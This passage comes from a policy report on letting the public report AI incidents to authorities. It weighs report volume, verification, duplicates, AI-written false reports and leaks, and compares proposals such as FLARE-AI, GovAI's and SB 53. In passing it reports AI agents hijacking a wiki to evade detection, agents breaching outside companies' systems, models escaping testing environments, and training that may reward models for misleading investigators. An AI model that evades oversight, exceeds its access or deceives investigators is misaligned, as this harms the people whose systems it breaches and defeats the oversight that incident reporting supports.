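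David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that research groups working with a company's permission depend on its goodwill for access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate, but it set the terms and gave them only a few days on site. Such researchers may be the outsiders who know most about a model, but SB 53 gives them no protection if they report to the state.

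The serious worry about reporting flaws to an authority is that details could leak to attackers before the flaws are fixed, and each extra recipient adds to that risk. Security researchers usually reduce the risk by giving the developer time to fix a flaw before they publish anything. They could also notify an authority confidentially during that time, as long as it can keep the report secret.

### People who are harmed

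The Algorithmic Justice League, a US organisation founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, began a project called CRASH (Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms) to study how people harmed by an algorithm could report the harm and obtain redress. The project's main publication, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway, François and colleagues, 2022), examined whether bug bounties, the payments software companies offer for finding security flaws, could also work for problems such as discrimination.

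The project's researchers want affected communities to help define harm because the definition determines what people look for. A company that writes the rules of a bounty will tend to pay for faults it already recognises, so others may go unnoticed. In earlier research, for example, Buolamwini found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, a gap that was not visible in the companies' headline accuracy figures.

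*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), which drew partly on a survey of 152 people in algorithmic auditing, recommended both standardised reporting of harm and notifying people when an algorithm makes decisions about them. Much reporting depends on this notice, since a rejected job applicant can't report a hiring tool that she doesn't know about.

CRASH produced research and recommendations but no official channel. Its central idea, that each community should define harm for itself, is difficult to put into law because an authority would struggle to compare reports or to tell companies in advance what they must avoid. This is less of a problem for a reporting form than for a penalty, since an authority could accept a person's own description of the harm and apply the legal categories afterwards.

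### What an authority can do

A company's inbox is the right place to get a model repaired, if people can find it. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Companies also cannot see the reports their competitors receive. Public databases bring cases together but rely on what others publish. The OECD's machine-compiled entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates the start of the wiki incident to May 2023, about three years too early.

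An authority with the right powers can demand a company's logs, connect reports about different companies, warn other potential victims and order a correction. In 2026, California's Attorney General and the EU's AI Office both demanded information from OpenAI, which the operators of an incident database have no power to do.

But not every authority has such powers or uses them well. LawAI notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken the law. In Australia, OpenAI's email sat unread in the public inbox for a day and a half, even though it came from the company responsible and described a real vulnerability. The agency then confirmed the problem within four days, and the government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. This useful response depended on somebody checking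 the inbox. The fourth premise therefore holds for an authority with investigators and legal powers, but much less for one with only a web form.

### What the companies want

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed a lot in a year. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. A year later it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). That definition would probably cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but probably not the wiki, which anyone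 could edit.

In September OpenAI backed four California bills and called for mandatory national rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, the bills deal with independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and biological threats. Reporting by the public is not among these subjects.

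Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but Meta refused to sign. TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, talked with SB 53's sponsor before the vote, but the legislature has released no record of what TechNet asked for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranges for its member companies to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another.

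None of these companies or groups appears to have taken a position on whether the public should be able to report incidents to an authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop FLARE-AI, but it does not send reports to a regulator.

Anthropic has come closest to proposing direct reporting by outsiders, in a draft federal bill that leaked in October. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to tell it about any imminent catastrophic risk they found within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected that other parts of the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised revisions.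 The bill would have people outside the company report directly to the government, but only registered specialists, whom the company under evaluation could be paying.

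## Noise, verification and the design of open reporting

Anthropic's draft bill would let only registered specialists report directly, which would keep reports few and their quality high. A form open to anyone would lose both advantages. The objections to such a form are mostly practical: officials would receive too many poor reports and be unable to check them, several people would report the same event, some would lie or submit cases invented by an AI, and dangerous or private details could leak.

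### Too many poor reports

Most people who use a public form will not have read the definition of a reportable incident, and some will report a rude answer or a wrong train time. Staff busy with those reports may miss an important one. Bommasani and colleagues say it is critical to weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them.

An example with invented figures illustrates how much staff time public reports can take. An authority receives 10,000 public reports a year, and 0.5% of them describe a genuine incident of the kind it is looking for. Staff screen each report for 15 minutes. The screen passes 90% of the genuine reports and 5% of the rest, and every report that passes gets a full four-hour check. The last column shows the results if only 0.05% of reports are genuine.

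| Illustration: 10,000 reports a year | 0.5% genuine | 0.05% genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports received | 50 | 5 |
| Genuine reports that pass the screen | 45 | 4.5 on average |
| All reports that pass the screen | about 543 | about 504 |
| Hours of screening | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Hours of full checks | about 2,170 | about 2,020 |
| Total hours | about 4,670 | about 4,520 |
| Hours per genuine report found | about 104 | about 1,000 |

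Fully checking all 10,000 reports would take 40,000 hours, or 800 hours for each of the 50 genuine ones. The screen greatly reduces this work, but it also rejects five of the genuine reports.

But the total is small. About 4,670 hours is a year's work for three people, and it barely changes when genuine reports become ten times rarer. Whether 104 hours per genuine report is too much depends on what the reports reveal. If one of them exposed a chatbot that was giving thousands of people dangerous advice about blood thinners, 104 hours would be worth spending, and 1,000 might be too.

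The share of genuine reports also depends on how the authority defines an incident. Under California's SB 53, an accurate report of a bleed that followed a chatbot's bad advice counts as noise, because it fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident. A wider definition would make some of that noise useful, even if people sent the same reports. The reporting form can also reduce screening time. If a few opening questions redirected complaints about train times and cut the average screening time to five minutes, the time in the first column would fall to about 67 hours per genuine report.

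American aviation shows that a public body can handle far more than 10,000 reports a year. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now generally receives more than that every month and has taken in over 2.3 million reports, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Anyone may report an event, however minor, and a dedicated staff analyses the reports. NASA can handle this volume partly because it skips verification, which is expensive. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not verify reports and instead passes information to authorities that can investigate.

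The comparison between aviation and AI is weakest on who reports. Most of NASA's reports come from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers, who know what a normal flight looks like. They have reason to trust the system because it is confidential and non-punitive. The regulator asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that its own enforcement role would put people off, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Aviation is therefore a good model for reports from engineers at AI companies, but a poorer guide to what chatbot users would send. A user who has been harmed may prefer to report to a body that can punish someone.

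### Claims that outsiders cannot prove

The man with the sore knee can send a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but screenshots are easy to fake. He probably doesn't know which version of the model he used or what hidden instructions it was following. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault, they need to know the model and version, the user's location, and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's app. Even Hugging Face could not at first name the company behind the attack on its systems.

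But a report only has to give the authority a good reason to ask the company, which can use the date and the user's account to find the conversation. The report doesn't have to prove anything itself. This works only if the authority can demand logs and the company has kept them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends rules on what data developers must preserve and more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it. Both would make outsiders' reports easier to check.

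The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer then has no logs, and there may be no other company to ask. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The owner of an infected computer might hold the only evidence. Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, can reward it for misleading investigators. An authority therefore can't assume a log is accurate just because it came from the company.

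Medicine has long used reports that nobody can fully prove. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report certain serious problems with drugs and medical devices, while patients and doctors may report voluntarily. A report does not prove that the product caused the harm, since people who take a drug also fall ill for other reasons. FDA staff use the reports to look for unusual patterns, which they then investigate by other means. A man who reported a bleed after following a chatbot's advice would likewise contribute to such a pattern.

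Patterns in incident reports are easier to find for medicines than for AI. Every packet from a batch of pills should contain the same drug, and the regulator can estimate how many people take it. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on the same day, and its developer may replace the model a month later. An AI authority would need version histories and usage figures from companies before it could tell an unusual cluster of reports from the number that a large user base would normally produce.

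### Duplicates and misleading counts

One faulty update could prompt 500 people to complain on the same day. One person could also report the same incident to the state, the developer and a public database, and a careless analyst might count it three times. Neither case has an agreed counting method. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments.

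Duplicate reports mostly help with finding problems. Five hundred independent reports of the same bad advice are stronger evidence than one, and they show roughly how far the problem has spread. The reports need to be independent because 500 people repeating one social media post add almost no evidence. Software can group similar reports before staff read them, so that the whole group takes little more work than a single case. Grouping also keeps reports that would fail the screen alone because each contains too little detail.

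Duplicates and gaps are a serious problem for statistics. The AI Incident Database does count incidents separately from reports about them. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. They checked its data on self-driving cars against California's records, because the state requires companies testing such cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, California recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never recorded more than four incidents in a month.

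The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 means that they rise and fall in step and 0 means no linear relationship. Allowing for late press coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough, since the database also includes Tesla crashes, in which a human was supposed to be supervising, and a few incidents outside California. But the test is unlikely to have been designed to discredit the database, since Sean McGregor, who founded it, is one of the test's authors.

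The content of the reports was more useful than their number. Abraham and colleagues read them and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and the October 2023 incident after which Cruise left the market. They already knew the industry's history, which made these turning points easier to identify than they would be with a new technology.

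The database's main bias comes from the press, which covers dramatic events and neglects minor ones. Public submissions only partly correct this, because each needs a source. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor depends on journalists even more, since a machine learning model compiles its entries from news reports. This keeps out spam, but it also leaves out any harm that no journalist covers. Without company logs, the database's editors and the monitor's software can check an account only against other published accounts.

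A rise in either collection could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have taken more interest. An authority with its own public form would have the same difficulty. It could use the reports to decide where to look, but it would need compulsory figures from companies to measure how often something goes wrong, like those California requires on collisions and miles driven.

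### Malicious and AI-written reports

A competitor, a disgruntled customer or a political campaign could send an authority hundreds of false reports, and AI makes them quick to write. A similar problem has already affected curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs in billions of devices and programs. Its volunteers used to pay people who found security flaws, but they received so many AI-written reports of imaginary flaws that they ended the scheme in January 2026. From February the project accepted reports on the software platform GitHub without payment, as TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* explains.

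Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had first tried gentler measures. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the "AI slop" gave way to "high quality chaos", perhaps in March 2026. The rewards ended at about the same time as better AI models arrived, so it is hard to say which did more to improve the reports. An authority that planned only for the clumsy machine-written reports of 2025 would be unprepared for the better ones.

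False reports can also take more time to handle when they are better written. If AI helped 30% of the false reports in the illustration pass the screen, instead of 5%, the time spent per genuine report would triple to about 325 hours. Rejecting all reports written with AI is a poor solution, because the same tools help honest people with weak English or no technical vocabulary describe what happened.

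An authority has some advantages over curl. It wouldn't offer money, which drew many of the bad reports. It can confirm a sender's email address, limit how many reports one account may file, and hear the company's side before acting. False reports would then waste time but do little harm to an innocent company. However, curl's developers can run the code to see whether a flaw exists, while an official can't check a report of a bleed by making it happen again.

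These measures make anonymous reporting harder, and some people will report only if nobody can identify them. NASA's compromise is confidentiality, which lets an authority know who sent a report and ask that person questions without naming them to their employer or the public.

Good reports can also overwhelm a system. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and other details to published software flaws, fell thousands of entries behind in 2024 after it cut back its analysis. Those flaws were already public and had standard identification numbers, which is more than most AI incident reports would have. An authority that opens a public reporting form therefore needs a budget for analyzing the reports it receives.

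### Leaks of dangerous or private details

A useful report may contain the exact wording that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, or somebody's medical history. An authority that collects thousands of such reports gives attackers a reason to break in. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk in any system that centralises information about flaws.

An authority can reduce the risk by collecting less. The first form might ask only for the type of danger and the model, leaving the working method for a secure conversation with a specialist. The authority can also restrict access to reports. According to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, Cal OES must limit access to reports about companies' internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know. An authority can still share lessons from reports while protecting the people who made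 them. NASA keeps reporters' identities confidential but lets anyone search and download its incident records.

Checking a report creates a privacy problem, because the authority may need to obtain the user's conversation from the company. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names from logs does not fully prevent people from identifying users. The authority could ask the user's permission before requesting the conversation, and request no others.

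### What the proposed designs would solve

The main proposals for reporting AI incidents deal with different parts of these problems, so they compete less than they seem to.

FLARE-AI addresses the quality of reports and how to get them to the right people. The twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed differ greatly in the information they collect. One of OpenAI's forms has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that people who send reports want a short form, which conflicts with the recipients' wish for detail.

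FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last question stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which questions follow. The person can then send one report to dozens of developers, security agencies and databases in a format their software can read, or download it without sending it. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which makes it a less attractive target for attackers.

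Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found and asked for changes such as an "unknown" option, which ordinary users would need even more. No one has yet tested whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a tool for coordination rather than legal compliance, although some of the organisations on its list have their own ways of forwarding reports to authorities.

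CSET's March 2024 proposal, by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, would take citizen reports from journalists and watchdog groups as well as the general public. When they surveyed existing efforts, Dixon and Frase found only two citizen-reporting organisations actively collecting AI incidents. Combining citizen reports with company reports can expose gaps in each. If hospitals and patients describe bleeds that the chatbot's developer never reported, the authority knows which company to question.

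GovAI's proposals focus on developers. They would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and would require independent investigations of the most serious cases. They would also pilot a safe harbor for companies that report early and candidly, rather than for outside researchers. None of the seven recommendations would create a public reporting channel, although GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that AI agents had breached and AI firms' own disclosures. Leaving out such a channel makes sense if better reporting duties would reveal the same facts sooner, but those duties would still do little about harms that developers cannot see.

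Matias and Zhang's October 2026 memo for New York, written at the Citizens and Technology Lab, starts from those blind spots. They want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the businesses that build agents with it, because a law based on training compute can miss a small model with wide permissions. They also want infrastructure that makes reporting easier, and strong standards on conflicts of interest. Easier reporting will bring in more poor reports as well as good ones, so their proposal needs a good triage system more than GovAI's does.

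Few countries have well-established incident reporting systems to build on. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Cal OES does not have to read the incident reports that the public sends it, so the value of public reporting in California depends heavily on how the agency triages them. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, lists triage among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. One of the co-authors, Michael Chen, has since joined Cal OES. The state's November proposals to expand incident reporting came after what the Governor of California called "dozens of recent incidents"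 in which models escaped their testing environments. If more company reports start to arrive, the same staff will have less time for public ones. A triage rule could protect some of that time, for example by requiring staff to read every public report of a death or serious injury within a few days.
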